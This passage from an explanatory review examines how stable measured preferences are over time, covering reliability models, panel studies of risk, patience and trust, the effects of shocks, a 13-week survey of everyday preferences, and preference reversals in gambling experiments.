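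One General Social Survey item, on confidence in the executive branch of the federal government, had an estimated reliability of 10, although the maximum is 1. The formula divides by $r_{13}$, the correlation between the first and third waves, so the estimate becomes very large when that correlation is close to zero. The correlation was probably low because Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush between the second and third waves, so people were in effect answering about different governments.

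### Trait, state and error

Heise's method puts a bad mood that lasts an afternoon in the same category as a misread question, because neither affects the answer in the next wave. Latent state-trait theory, which the psychologist Rolf Steyer and others developed, separates the two. It splits a person's score into three parts:

$$\text{score} = \text{trait} + \text{state} + \text{error}$$

The trait is the person's usual level, and the state is a real departure from it on a particular occasion. For example, Ben may usually like burgers a little, want one badly on a Friday when he is hungry, and then tick the wrong box. His hunger is part of the state, while ticking the wrong box is error. The state can also include context effects, such as a burger display next to the till.

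A researcher needs at least two measurements on each occasion to separate the state from error. Suppose customers answer two similar questions about burgers each time, and answers to the two questions correlate at 0.7 on the same day and 0.5 on different days. If both questions measure the preference equally well and states fade between occasions, the trait accounts for 50% of the variation, the state for the extra 20% that same-day answers share, and error for the remaining 30%. With only one question a day, the researcher could still attribute 50% to the trait but could not divide the rest between state and error.

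This limitation matters for *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people express themselves online. The researchers analysed three posts from each of 1,667 Reddit users who had posted in at least three communities. They used two methods to score every post on 26 measures of personality, values, motivation and attitudes to risk. One method looked up words in dictionaries of emotional and social terms, and the other used a language model to pick out psychological patterns. In both methods, a language model then filled in standard questionnaires as if it had written the post.

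On average, 27% of the variation in the combined scores was between users, and the other 73% was between posts by the same user. Harry and colleagues attribute the 73% to passing states and conclude that context shapes what people express two to three times as much as stable differences between them do. But the 73% also includes error, because they didn't estimate it separately from state.

They argue that noise cannot explain the result, because the between-user share was similar for all 26 measures and both scoring methods, and because scores differed between communities in ways that earlier research would predict. The community differences are good evidence that the scores contain some real information. The similar shares are weaker evidence, since noise that affected every measure about equally would also produce them.

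Harry and Feng (2026), who both worked on the original study, later wrote in *Personas Are Not People* that the Reddit figure was reached "without removing measurement noise". They still consider the result consistent with psychological research, which has found that behaviour varies more within a person from moment to moment than between people.

One reason to take the noise seriously is that, in the original study, the two methods' scores for the same posts on the same measure correlated at only 0.06 on average. Harry and colleagues attribute this to differences in calibration, but a correlation would not fall because one method gave higher scores or used a wider range. They also point out that within a typical post, the two methods' sets of 26 scores correlated at 0.71. That could happen because some questionnaires produce higher numbers than others for almost everybody.

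The main conclusion depends on how much of the total variation is error. If error is more than 46%, less than 27% is left for state, and stable differences between users matter more than context. That much error is quite possible, because the two scoring methods agree so little.

### How the correlation falls over time

If part of what people like is permanent and part of it fades, test-retest correlations should drop at first and then level off. The Meta-analytic Stability and Change model, which Ivana Anusic and Ulrich Schimmack introduced in 2016, describes this curve. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, used the model to compare measures of risk preference. They give the correlation between two waves as

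$$r_{t2-t1} = \text{rel} \times \left(\text{change} \times (\text{stabch}^{\text{time}} - 1) + 1\right)$$

Here rel is the reliability, change is the share of the reliable differences between people that comes from changing factors, stabch is how stable those factors are from one year to the next, and time is the number of years between waves. When time is close to zero, the correlation is close to rel. As time increases, $\text{stabch}^{\text{time}}$ shrinks towards zero and the correlation levels off at rel × (1 − change).

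If change is 0, people keep their places permanently and the curve is flat. If change is 1, no differences between people are permanent and the curve eventually falls to zero, as it would if Heise's model continued with the same stability every year. The burger correlations of 0.50 after one year and 0.45 after two fit a change of 1, with rel at 0.56 and stabch at 0.90. But they fit equally well with a change of one third, meaning that only a third of the reliable differences can change, with rel at 0.60 and stabch at 0.50.

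| Years between waves | Everything can change | Only a third can change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 0.40 |

A researcher could not distinguish these two possibilities after three yearly waves, even with perfect data, but could do so easily after ten years. In the right-hand column, the changing part loses half its influence every year, so it behaves like a slow passing state around a fixed preference. In the left-hand column, losing half takes between six and seven years, and someone's place in the group today barely predicts their place in twenty years.

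If the shortest interval in the data is a year, states that last only hours or days have faded by the second wave, so the model counts them as error.

### Do people keep their new answers?

When someone changes an answer, a researcher can also check whether they give the new answer again later. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used this idea to compare two accounts of how people form opinions. Under active updating, a person starts from their last answer and adjusts it, so a change persists until something else changes it. Under settled dispositions, a person has a fixed level $U$ and every departure from it is temporary:

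$$\text{active updating: } y_t = y_{t-1} + v_t \qquad\qquad \text{settled dispositions: } y_t = U + v_t$$

Suppose Ben rates burgers 5 in the first wave and 8 in the second. If he has updated, the best guess for the third wave is 8. If he has a settled disposition, the two ratings are equally good evidence of his usual level, so the best guess is their average, 6.5. Kiley and Vaisey's test estimates how much weight the second answer deserves relative to the first:

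$$E(y_3) = \alpha + \phi\beta\,y_2 + (1-\phi)\beta\,y_1$$

The weight $\phi$ is 0.5 if everyone has a settled disposition and moves towards 1 as more of the change persists. The parameter $\beta$ measures how well the two earlier answers together predict the third, and $\alpha$ is a constant.

They applied the test to 183 items from the General Social Survey between 2006 and 2014, including opinions on government spending and gender roles and habits such as going to bars. For 75 items, the data favoured a $\phi$ of exactly 0.5, so there was no sign of updating. The other 108 showed some updating, but usually not much. Most of the 183 estimates were between 0.5 and 0.6.

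One item asked whether a woman who becomes pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered in all three waves, 257 changed their answer between the first and the second. If all these changes were temporary, the unusual answer was as likely to be in the first wave as in the second, so about half of the 257, or 129 people, should have repeated their new answer in the third wave. The actual number was 147. The difference of about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, is evidence of lasting change. This item's $\phi$ was 0.62, higher than for three quarters of the items.

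The clearest exceptions involved public events. Answers to all six questions about gay rights showed updating during a period when leading politicians were changing their positions on gay marriage. Confidence in the executive branch had a $\phi$ of 0.95 in the panel where the president changed between the first two waves, but only 0.57 in a panel that fell entirely within Obama's presidency. People may have wanted the same things from a government throughout and updated their answers because they had a different government to judge.

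Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge that noise pulls $\phi$ towards 0.5, which makes these results harder to interpret. With the burger correlations of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.45, their formula gives a $\phi$ of about 0.58, which looks like weak updating. But Heise's model produces the same correlations when real changes carry over from each wave to the next and the ratings have a reliability of 0.56. A $\phi$ just above 0.5 can therefore mean that people mostly return to a settled level, or that they update but the question measures their views poorly. The test also misses changes that move everyone in the same direction, because $\alpha$ absorbs them.

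Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, repeated the comparison with models that fit all three answers instead of only predicting the last one. They analysed the three panels separately, which gave 536 item-panel combinations. The settled dispositions model fitted better in 71% and the active updating model in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. Among items that appeared in every panel, the settled dispositions model fitted better all three times for 69.

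The results favoured updating every time for only three items: reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home. The gun item is a useful check on the method, since a gun that someone buys usually stays in the house. But for 58 items, the results favoured updating in at least one panel and settled dispositions in another, so classifying an item from a single panel is not very dependable.

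Four years may also be too short to see much lasting change. In *Change in personal culture over the life course*, Lersch (2023) used six panels from five countries, some following people for decades, to test a model in which each person's answers could follow their own straight line over time. This model did better than both of Kiley and Vaisey's for 297 of 428 items, while the settled dispositions model still did best for 112. The lasting changes averaged about 0.07 standard deviations per decade, which was small compared with the stable differences between people.

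Large samples can detect even tiny changes, so the number of items that show any change is a poor measure of how much people change. In *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues (2023) therefore estimated the amount of change in 609 items from seven surveys, using Lersch's straight-line model. Stable differences between people typically accounted for 55% to 70% of the variation in answers, and lasting change for 3% to 8%. The remaining 22% to 37% was a mixture of noise and temporary change.

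The share attributed to lasting change is small partly because of how Edelmann and colleagues define it. They count any change before a person's first interview as a stable difference, even if it happened the year before. During the panel, they count change as lasting only if it follows a straight line. If someone came to love burgers for three years and then tired of them, that change would mostly fall into the remainder, along with the effects of being hungry on the day or misreading the question.

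## How stable measured preferences are over weeks and years

Most research on the stability of preferences is about risk. Bagaïni and colleagues calculated 74,264 test-retest correlations, over intervals of up to 20 years, using data from 33 panels that together had 579,114 respondents and 358 measures of risk preference. They fitted Anusic and Schimmack's model of how these correlations fall as the interval lengthens.

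### Risk preference in 33 panels

The measures are of three types. Some panels asked people how willing they are to take risks, either in general or in an area such as health or work. Others asked how often people do risky things, for example how many alcoholic drinks they had in the past week. The third type is a behavioural task, such as choosing between lotteries or deciding how far to pump up a simulated balloon.

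| Type of measure | Average reliability | 95% interval | Most reliable area | Least reliable area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-described willingness to take risks | 0.61 | 0.52 to 0.70 | Recreation, 0.66 | Work, 0.52 |
| Reported frequency of risky acts | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 | Smoking, 0.91 | Ethics, 0.18 |
| Behavioural tasks | 0.25 | 0.17 to 0.34 | Investment, 0.33 | Insurance, 0.21 |

Suppose a researcher measures pairs of people twice, and no one's preferences change. If scores follow a bell curve and the measure has a reliability of 0.61, the person who scores higher the first time will also score higher the second time in about 71% of pairs. With a reliability of 0.25, this happens in 58% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

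The figure for tasks is lower mostly because task scores are noisier, not because people's attitudes to risk change quickly. Noise here includes any mood that fades before the next wave. Task scores correlate weakly even over short intervals, and the correlation then falls less with time than it does for the other two types. The model's estimates of how much people change were similar for all three. The evidence on tasks is also thin, since they supplied only 1,674 of the correlations, over shorter intervals, and nearly all of them concerned money.

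Measured preferences are noisy partly because people misunderstand the tasks. Chuang and Schechter (2015), in *Stability of Experimental and Survey Measures of Risk, Time, and Social Preferences*, followed villagers in rural Paraguay, where the median participant had five years of schooling. They asked people to choose between 50,000 guaraníes for sure and an even chance of 50,000 or 100,000. The gamble can never pay less than the sure amount, yet 19% of people in 2007 and 27% in 2009 turned it down, even after a second explanation. If equally many people chose correctly by luck, 38% in 2007 and 54% in 2009 did not understand the question. People's answers to the risk questions in 2007 barely predicted their answers in 2009, and excluding everyone who had turned down the better option did not improve the prediction.

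Tasks can give more stable estimates under good conditions. Chung, Kadlec and colleagues (2017), in *Valuation in major depression is intact and stable in a non-learning environment*, had 98 adults make nine choices between a safer and a riskier gamble on up to four visits, about five and a half weeks apart. Estimates of risk preference correlated between visits at an average of 0.54 among people with depression and 0.57 among those without. The researchers excluded anyone who always chose the gamble with the lower average payout, which removed some of the confusion that Chuang and Schechter found. They also estimated how sensitive each person's choices were to differences in utility, like the β in the logistic choice model. This sensitivity correlated at 0.57 among people with depression and 0.48 among those without, so some people's choices seem to be consistently noisier than others'.

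Averaging repeated measurements also improves reliability. Under the standard formula, about five sittings would raise it from 0.25 to about 0.61. Few panels could run that many sittings, since the tasks need long instructions and often real payments.

Reliability depends most on the area of life when people report how often they do something. Reports of smoking have a reliability of 0.91, but that may reflect addiction more than a steady appetite for risk. For self-described willingness to take risks, and for smoking, drinking and drug use, test-retest correlations are highest in middle age and lower among the young and the old. Task scores show no such pattern, perhaps because noise hides it. Bagaïni and colleagues found no substantial difference in reliability between men and women.

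The characteristics that Bagaïni and colleagues recorded together explained only half of the variation in test-retest correlations. The panel the data came from explained the largest share, 19%, compared with 14% for the area of life and 4% for the type of measure. Something about how each survey collected its data affects how stable preferences appear, but nobody has identified what. An estimate from one panel may therefore not apply to another.

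### Is there one underlying risk preference?

Bagaïni and colleagues compared measures of risk preference that the same people had answered in the same wave. The average correlation was 0.17, and between measures of different types it was about 0.1 or less. We would expect higher correlations if each person had a single attitude to risk that affected all their decisions.

Noise lowers these correlations as well as those between waves. Zhu, Shou and Smithson (2025), in *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability*, give the usual correction, which divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

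$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{XY}}{\sqrt{R_X R_Y}}$$

Applying it to the averages gives a rough idea of how well the measures would agree without noise.

| Measures compared | Observed correlation | Corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|
| Two self-descriptions | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Two reports of frequency | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Two behavioural tasks | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Measures of different types | 0.1 or less | 0.26 or less |

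If different measures captured a single risk preference, their corrected correlations would be close to 1. The last row is too far below 1 for noise to explain the gap. Bagaïni and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using a different method, finding that reliability explained less than 1% of the differences in how well pairs of measures agreed.

The 0.80 for behavioural tasks is uncertain. A figure that high would suggest that the tasks measure much the same thing, though with a lot of error, but given the uncertainty in both averages, the true figure could be as low as 0.5. Other evidence suggests it is lower still. Zhu and colleagues describe research by Renato Frey and others in which eight behavioural tasks correlated with each other at less than 0.10, although their six-month test-retest correlations were between 0.29 and 0.63. Tasks may correlate mainly when they are similar, as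 Chuang and Schechter concluded from their review of experimental games.

Bagaïni and colleagues suggest several reasons for the disagreement. Self-descriptions are about attitudes, while the other measures are about behaviour. Reports of frequency depend on opportunity, since someone without a car cannot drive recklessly even if they would enjoy it. Lottery tasks require some skill with numbers, and their strict rules may leave little room for a person's usual habits.

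These explanations are compatible both with several separate risk preferences, such as one for money and another for health, and with one broad preference that modestly influences many decisions. Either way, a finding that "risk preference" is stable applies only to the measure that produced it. The choice of measure can even change whether a person is classified as risk-averse, neutral or risk-seeking. In one comparison that Zhu and colleagues cite, any two of three common methods gave the same classification only 55% to 56% of the time.

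### Patience, altruism and trust

Economists usually measure time preference, or patience, by asking people to choose between a smaller amount of money soon and a larger amount later. Meier and Sprenger (2015), in *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences*, did this at a free tax-filing centre in Boston in 2007 and 2008. Each person made 22 choices between $50 later and $14 to $49 sooner, and one person in ten received the money from one of their choices. The average choices were almost identical in the two years. Among the 203 people who gave usable answers both times, the correlation between the two years was about 0.5, and 43% switched from the sooner to the later payment at the same point in both years.

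Using tax records, the researchers found that changes in income, employment and family did not predict whose answers would change. Meier and Sprenger suggest that the remaining instability may be error, which would mean that many people's patience was steadier than a correlation of 0.5 implies.

The other studies below come from Chuang and Schechter's review.

| Preference | People | Interval | Correlation |
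|---|---|---|---|
| Patience | 203 low-income Americans | 1 year | About 0.5 |
| Patience | 961 people in Mali | 1 week | 0.61 to 0.67 |
| Patience | 336 to 516 Americans | 1 week to 14 months | 0.33 to 0.68 |
| Patience | 46 to 81 American students | 1 to 12 months | 0.57 to 0.75 |
| Patience | 95 to 123 Amerindians in Bolivia | 3 to 12 months | 0.004 to 0.46 |
| Trust in a money game | 22 German students | 1 year | 0.69 |
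| Altruism in a money game | 40 German students | 3 months | 0.09 to 0.48 |
| Giving to a shared project | 196 people in Vietnam | 6 years | 0.12 to 0.28 |

The correlations for patience are generally a little higher than those for risk, which ranged from 0.13 to 0.55 in the review's studies with at least 100 people. The patience correlations also seem to fall slowly. According to *Reliability assessment of temporal discounting measures in virtual reality environments*, Kirby found a correlation of 0.77 over five weeks and 0.71 over a year. If hardly anyone's patience changed in the first five weeks, people's true patience at the start and end of the year would correlate at about 0.92 (0.71 / 0.77). All these figures may be somewhat too high because, as Chuang and Schechter warn, researchers are less likely to write up results that show no correlation, and journals are less likely to accept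 them.

The evidence on altruism and trust is much weaker. The correlation of 0.69 comes from only 22 students, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9. In the longest study, *Social preferences are stable over long periods of time*, Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Nam (2014) observed the same villagers in Vietnam on four occasions between 2005 and 2011. Two of the occasions were experiments, and on the other two people made real contributions, one of money and one of labour. The researchers call the correlation between contributions strong, but at 0.12 to 0.28 it is lower than in the other studies. This is not surprising, because each contribution was a single act and the settings differed a lot. People who gave more on one occasion tended to give more years later, which is reasonable evidence of some lasting generosity.

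In Paraguay, survey answers about trust were more stable than behaviour in games. Chuang and Schechter asked each person what share of people they trusted in the world, in their village and among their close neighbours. Nearly all the answers were significantly correlated between surveys, and more specific questions tended to get steadier answers. Among 39 people who answered in 2002, 2007 and 2010, the correlation was no weaker over eight years than over shorter periods. This suggests, by the same reasoning as Heise's three-wave method, that most of the disagreement between surveys was noise.

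Chuang and Schechter measured altruism by how much money people gave to another household in a game. They ran four versions of the game in 2007 and again in 2009, and the amounts people gave in the two years were not significantly correlated in any version. Only the two smallest villages took part in 2009, so the test could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

Trust also depends on what people believe about their neighbours. In 2002 one participant gave all his money to an anonymous partner, who could have returned some of it but kept everything. When the researchers came back five years later, he told them he had learned his lesson. He may have wanted the same things as before but expected less from other people.

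### Disasters, recessions and the pandemic

Even if preferences drift only slowly in ordinary times, a large shock might move them suddenly. Many studies have examined this, and their results conflict. Chuang and Schechter list five studies in which natural disasters made people more averse to risk, six in which disasters made them less averse, and two that found no effect or an inconsistent one. The findings on patience, trust and altruism are just as mixed.

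Baumann's (2023) master's thesis, *Stability of Risk Preferences in the Field*, combined 58 studies of disasters, conflicts, economic crises and the pandemic. About half found that people became less willing to take risks, a quarter found that they became more willing, and a quarter found no effect or a mixed one. On average, willingness to take risks fell by a tiny 0.043 standard deviations. With a difference that small, a random person from after a shock would be less willing to take risks than a random person from before it about 51% of the time. Their results differed very widely, however, so the average is compatible with sizeable effects in opposite directions.

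Researchers rarely know in advance where a disaster will happen, so many of these studies have no measurements from before it and compare people who lived through it with people who did not. This is a basic weakness, because the two groups may have differed before the disaster. For example, people who are comfortable with risk may be more likely to live on a flood plain.

A shock can also change choices while leaving preferences alone. In another of the Paraguayan questions, people chose between 50,000 guaraníes for sure and an even chance of 20,000 or 100,000. Suppose a farmer already has $y$ thousand guaraníes and their utility is the logarithm of their total money. They will take the gamble if

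$$(y+100)(y+20) > (y+50)^2$$

which is true whenever $y$ is more than 25. A farmer whose money falls from 30,000 to 20,000 will therefore switch from the gamble to the sure amount, even though the utility function is the same. An analyst who ignored the farmer's finances would report that they had become more averse to risk.

Measures of patience may also reflect how much cash people have at the time. In a study of low-income Americans that Chuang and Schechter describe, people were more eager for immediate money just before payday than just after it, but their choices about non-monetary rewards and about risk did not differ. The most likely explanation is that they were short of cash before payday. In the Malian study, people became more patient in weeks when their income or savings unexpectedly rose and less patient when they fell. Changes in available cash could explain this too.

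Several studies that measured preferences before and after everyday misfortunes found no effect. In Paraguay, losses of income, theft and illness had no consistent effect on people's choices or survey answers. In rural Malawi, researchers found that deaths in the family and poor incomes did not change people's patience. Studies in richer countries found no effect of changes in income, employment or health on risk preference. Preferences may still have changed slightly in these studies, since a noisy measure can easily miss a small effect.

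The evidence on recessions is more consistent. Luo, Reich and Mußhoff (2023), in *Does the COVID-19 pandemic lockdown affect risk attitudes?*, conclude from earlier research that economic crises make people more averse to risk, usually for a long time. Baumann likewise found that economic shocks accounted for much of the small average effect. Some of this may be because people have less money after a recession, as in the farmer's case.

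Many panels were already running when the pandemic began, so researchers could compare people's preferences before and during it. Luo and colleagues used a survey of about 2,100 rural households in Thailand, whose members rated their willingness to take risks in 2019 and again in late 2020. The length of the lockdown differed between villages, so the researchers could check whether longer lockdowns went with larger changes. They found no considerable change overall. People who worked outside farming did become less willing to take risks, possibly because the lockdown threatened their jobs more. But because the overall result was null, this subgroup effect needs confirmation from other data.

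Elsewhere the results depended partly on how researchers measured risk preference. Luo and colleagues cite a study in which people rated themselves as less willing to take risks during the pandemic but chose riskier lotteries. The two types of measure correlate weakly, which makes this difference less surprising. Most studies that used self-ratings found that willingness to take risks fell, while those that used lotteries found increases, decreases and no change. *Heterogeneity in Risk-Taking During the COVID-19 Pandemic* describes an experiment with 598 American students, who were risk-averse on average, whereas students before the pandemic had been roughly risk-neutral.

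Some of the effects were temporary. French students became less averse to risk during the lockdown but were back at their earlier level four months after it. By contrast, researchers still found lower risk aversion five years after the 2011 earthquake in eastern Japan. Survivors of Hurricane Katrina changed direction, tolerating more risk soon after the storm and somewhat less a year later. A study that measures people only once after a shock cannot distinguish these patterns, and differences in the timing of measurement may explain some of the conflict between studies.

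The effect of a shock may also depend on a person's age and past experience. Constantino, d'Adda and colleagues (2024), in *Global Evidence of the Impacts of Natural Disasters on Economic Preferences*, compared people in 64 countries. Those who had recently experienced a disaster were on average more averse to risk and less patient, generous and trusting, though greater exposure over a lifetime may go with higher trust. Gavresi and Sintos (2025), in *Scarred by Nature*, found that people who had experienced a disaster between the ages of 18 and 25 were more averse to risk later in life. If that link is causal, some shocks do have lasting effects on preferences, at least when they come in early adulthood.

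### Everyday preferences over 13 weeks

Attitudes to risk and patience are broad, and most panels measure them a year or more apart. Much less is known about how everyday preferences, such as a taste for spicy food or crowded places, change over a few weeks. Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026), in *HorizonBench*, collected data on such changes to make the simulated users in a test of AI assistants more realistic.

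In one study, 160 people took seven surveys over 13 weeks. Each time, they rated 52 everyday preferences on a seven-point scale. They also described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks, picked six preferences it might affect and rated those. Two weeks later, they reported whether the experience had happened and rated the same six preferences again.

Li and colleagues counted an event as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. Of the 470 events that had taken place or were under way and had complete ratings, 17.5% met this definition (95% interval 13.2% to 21.9%). The ratings that moved changed by 3.64 points on average. The share of events that count depends heavily on the three-point threshold.

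| Smallest move that counts | Share of events | Average number of ratings that moved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% | 3.9 |
| 2 points | 45.7% | 3.0 |
| 3 points | 17.5% | 2.6 |
| 4 points | 6.6% | 2.6 |

Li and colleagues chose a three-point threshold to capture large changes, which is sensible because a one-point move could easily be response noise. But their rule excludes events after which all six ratings moved, arguably the clearest cases of change. The rule suits the simulation, where an event alters two to five preferences at a time, better than it suits a general estimate of how often people change.

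A more serious problem is that the 17.5% has no baseline, since ratings also move when nothing has happened. If each rating had a 13% chance of moving three points by accident, independently of the others, about 17.5% of events would qualify even if no event had any effect. An average of 2.2 ratings would then move in the qualifying cases. The actual average was 2.6, so large moves cluster more than independent noise would predict. Real effects would produce such clusters, but so would a bad mood on the day of the survey or a few careless participants, since someone who answered both surveys at random would meet the three-point rule about 77% of the time.

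People also rated six preferences before and after events that were then delayed or cancelled. Li and colleagues left these cases out of the estimate, but the cases could serve as a comparison group. If 12% of them met the same rule, the events that took place would account for only about five or six of the 17.5 percentage points. This comparison would be far more informative than the 17.5% alone, though imperfect, because a cancelled holiday can itself affect a person and looking forward to an event may change preferences before it happens.

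Two weeks is also too short to show that a change lasts. People kept rating the six preferences in later surveys, so researchers could use Kiley and Vaisey's test to see whether the new ratings persisted or returned to their earlier levels.

The participants were also unusual. About 87% worked in data annotation or AI training, nearly all were under 40, and 80% were single. People who rate things for a living may use a seven-point scale more consistently than others, or they may rush through the ratings. Younger adults also tend to have less stable risk preferences than middle-aged adults. The 17.5% is therefore a poor estimate of how often events change preferences in the wider population.

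Participants also predicted their own future ratings, which could show whether people know how their tastes will change. George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin proposed in 2003 that people overestimate how similar their future tastes will be to their present ones, a pattern they called projection bias. The hungry office workers in Amsterdam who ordered junk food for the following week are an example. Li and colleagues point out that their data could test for projection bias, but they report no results from the forecasts. The data came out only in November 2026, and no other analysis seems to have appeared yet.

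The analysis will have to allow for noise in the ratings. A person whose tastes never change might predict a 5 every time and then give ratings of 4, 6 and 5. The forecasts would look too flat, even though the person was right about their tastes. A better test would be whether people systematically underestimate changes that persist over several surveys.

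## Preferences that depend on how the question is asked

Repeating a question can show that a person's answers are noisy or have changed over time. Both descriptions assume that the person had a preference before anyone asked. Many psychologists doubt this, at least for complicated or unfamiliar options. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, concludes from two decades of experiments that people often work out such preferences on the spot rather than recall them from memory. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in a later book also called *The Construction of Preference*, add that the cues people use to do this can mislead them. According to Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008), people's preferences can also change while they are deciding.

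John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson describe people as adapting their decision strategy to the task. Someone choosing between two jobs might ignore everything the jobs have in common, or take the one that is better on whatever matters most to them. Someone naming an acceptable salary for each job might start from their current pay and adjust it. Choosing between the jobs and naming salaries for them can therefore favour different jobs.

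In most of the models so far, an answer is a preference plus noise, and an analyst with enough answers can average the noise away. If people construct preferences as they answer, the method of asking matters too. One way to write this is to let the utility of an option with attributes $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ depend on the method $m$:

$$U_m(x) = w_{m1}x_1 + w_{m2}x_2 + \cdots$$

Here $w_{m1}$ is the weight that the first attribute gets under method $m$. Averaging many answers to one type of question gives a precise estimate of the weights for that type, but the estimate may be wrong for other types. A canteen customer might always pick the salad over the burger, yet name a higher price for the burger. Asking both questions a hundred times would not settle which dish they prefer.

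Economic theory assumes procedure invariance, which means that equivalent ways of asking give the same ranking. Zhu and colleagues suggest that measures of risk preference agree so poorly partly because this assumption fails.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The best-known failure is preference reversal, which Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, demonstrated with pairs of bets. In each pair, one bet offered a high chance of a modest win and the other a lower chance of a large one. Lichtenstein and Slovic also released part of an interview with a student who had considered this pair:

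| | Possible win | Possible loss | Average result | His three selling prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 400 points (35 chances in 36) | 100 points (1 in 36) | 386 points | 400, 400, 400 |
| Long shot | 1,600 points (11 in 36) | 150 points (25 in 36) | 385 points | 500, 650, 550 |

He chose the safer bet all three times. He then had to imagine owning each bet and name the lowest price at which he would sell it. A roulette wheel set an offer, which he received if it was at least as high as his price. Otherwise he played the bet. His best strategy was to name what the bet was worth to him, since a higher price could make him miss a good offer and a lower one could make him sell too cheaply. His prices for the long shot varied by 150 points, so they contained some noise, but even the lowest was 100 points above his price for the safer bet.

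Someone who acted on all these answers would lose money. An experimenter could sell him the long shot for 550 points, let him swap it for the safer bet, and then buy the safer bet from him for 400. He would be 150 points poorer and own neither bet, and the experimenter could start again. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 participants whose preferences had reversed. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so after hearing about this money pump. The other two insisted that their original answers were how they really felt.

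The table shows how often people reversed in the three experiments. Only the third paid out on the bets.

| Experiment | People | Type of price | Chose the safer bet: priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot: priced the safer bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173 | Selling | 83% | 6% |
| 2 | 66 | Buying | 51% | 27% |
| 3 | 14 | Selling | 56% | 11% |

Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether noise alone could explain this. Suppose that people truly prefer the safer bet in a share $p$ of cases, and sometimes report the opposite of their preference when choosing or when pricing. Let $a$ be the share of cases in which they choose the safer bet and price it higher, and $d$ the share in which they do both for the long shot. Let $b$ and $c$ be the shares of the two kinds of reversal, in the order of the table's last two columns. Then

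$$p(1-p) = \frac{ad - bc}{(a+d)-(b+c)}$$

In the first experiment $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ were 0.085, 0.425, 0.031 and 0.459, so the right-hand side is about 0.29. But $p(1-p)$ is never more than 0.25, so no value of $p$ fits. The other two experiments also gave impossible values.

The test assumes that pricing mistakes are equally likely in both directions, which may be wrong. A sensible price for the student's safer bet could not exceed 400 points, whereas a careless price for the long shot could go as high as 1,600. Noise could therefore explain some of the imbalance, but probably not all of it, because people in the first experiment who reversed had reported preferences just as strong as those of people who did not.

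Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people who name a price start from the amount they could win and do not adjust it down far enough. People who choose between bets have no such starting point and can compare the bets on each attribute. Results from the 49 pairs of bets in the second experiment support this. When the long shot's prize was larger relative to the other prize, more people priced the long shot higher (a correlation of 0.55), but the relative size of the prizes was almost unrelated to which bet people chose (−0.03). The possible losses strongly affected choices but not prices.

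### Attempts to make reversals disappear

Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* found that the effect extended beyond students to gamblers at a Las Vegas casino. For a typical pair of bets in that study, 87% of those who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the long shot.

Economists had good reasons to doubt the finding, and Grether and Plott (1979) set out to discredit it for economics in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*. They listed 13 objections. For example, the incentives might have been too weak, or people might have been indifferent between the bets, named high prices out of a habit of bargaining, or behaved oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. They designed their experiments to address these objections, and reversals were still common. Robert Reilly later put the money on the desk in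 front of participants and raised the possible losses, which lowered the rate of reversals somewhat, but many remained.

Markets had more effect. According to Slovic, two studies, one of them by Cox and Grether, eliminated reversals in markets where people repeated the task, saw the results and paid heavily for inconsistency. Cox and Grether published their study in 1996 as *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, and Collins and James (2015) say more cautiously that it reduced reversals.

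To find out what causes the remaining reversals, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, had people compare each bet with a sum of money between their two prices. For the student above, the sum could be 500 points. If he took 500 points over the long shot, he had overpriced the long shot, since he had asked for more than 500 points for it. If he took the safer bet over 500 points, he had underpriced the safer bet. If he preferred the long shot to 500 points and 500 points to the safer bet, his preferences were circular, since he had chosen the safer bet over the long shot. Circular preferences explained 10% of reversals. The other 90% came from a mismatch between pricing and choosing, and overpricing of the long shot accounted for nearly two thirds of all reversals.

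"Overpricing" here means only that the price was too high to match the person's choices. The choices could equally well be the mistake.

Tversky and colleagues argue that winnings count for more in pricing because a price and a prize are both amounts of money. To test this, researchers replaced the cash with prizes such as a dinner for two or a week's cinema pass, and reversals fell from 41% to 24%. The same explanation predicts reversals even when no risk is involved. Asked to choose between $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years, 74% of people took the earlier payment. When asked how much each payment was worth in cash today, 75% put the higher value on the later one. The same people would therefore look more impatient in a study that uses choices than in one that uses prices.

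The differences can be very large in questions about public policy. In one problem Slovic describes, 67% of people chose a road safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in a number that would make the two equally good. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. A government that wanted to follow public opinion would choose a different programme depending on which survey it used.

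### Arbitrary first answers and orderly later ones

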